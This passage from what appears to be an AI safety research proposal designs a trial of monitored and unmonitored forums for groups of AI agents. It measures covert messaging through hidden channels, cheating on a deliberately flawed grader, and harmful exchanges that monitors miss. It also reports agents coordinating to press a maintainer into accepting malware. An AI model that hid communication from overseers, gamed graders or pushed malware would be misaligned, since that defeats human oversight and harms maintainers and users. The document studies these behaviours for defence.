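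A monitored venue should also take reports from outsiders. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to set up a channel for such reports. Anderson writes that Anthropic's agents coordinated while pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malware. Someone in that position needs an address to write to and an answer within hours.

### A trial

Researchers could test the idea by giving groups of agents the same hard tasks under three conditions: no venue, an unmonitored forum and a monitored forum. Some tasks should be solvable, some very hard, and some should lack a necessary file. An automatic grader would have a known flaw that lets agents cheat, and a stricter check after the run would show which answers were honest.

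All three conditions would need a sealed imitation of the internet, with a package store and a wiki where agents could leave messages. The instructions in every condition would forbid leaving messages there. In the monitored condition, agents would know that people and other models read the forum, and staff would remove false results. In the unmonitored condition, nobody would look at the forum until the run ended.

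Every group should also have the same page for reporting broken tasks, with staff who reply equally quickly. Otherwise, the reporting page alone might explain a good result for the monitored forum.

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Unsanctioned contact | Share of groups in which agents exchange messages through the imitation store or wiki |
| Rule-breaking | Share of agents that cheat, attack a system or break the venue's rules |
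| Honest reports | Share of broken tasks that agents report, with false reports counted separately |
| Task success | Share of solvable tasks with answers that pass the strict check |

The number of groups matters more than the number of agents, because agents in one group influence each other. Suppose unsanctioned contact occurs in 60% of groups without a venue and 30% of groups with a monitored one. Researchers would need about 42 groups per condition for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 20 agents per group, the three conditions would need 2,520 agents, far fewer than the 20,000 or more in DeepMind's second study. But if the monitored venue reduced contact only to 50%, the trial would need nearly 390 groups per condition.

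Comparing the monitored forum with the unmonitored one separates the effect of supervision from the effect of having a place to talk. If both forums reduced unsanctioned contact equally, agents would probably be leaving the hidden channels because they had somewhere else to go. If the monitored forum reduced unsanctioned contact but led to more cheating than having no venue, it would be spreading bad ideas faster than reviewers could remove them.

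The sealed environment would also let researchers measure how a monitored forum changes the number of harmful exchanges and how many go unnoticed. One team would review the forum as monitors would in normal use, while another would count every exchange from the complete logs, including hidden channels the first team couldn't see.

The agents should not be able to tell that they are in a trial, since knowing could make them behave better or look for tricks. Researchers should also repeat the trial with several models, including one that has used the venue throughout its training. A new forum may work well for agents that have never seen one, but training could teach later versions to exploit its weaknesses.
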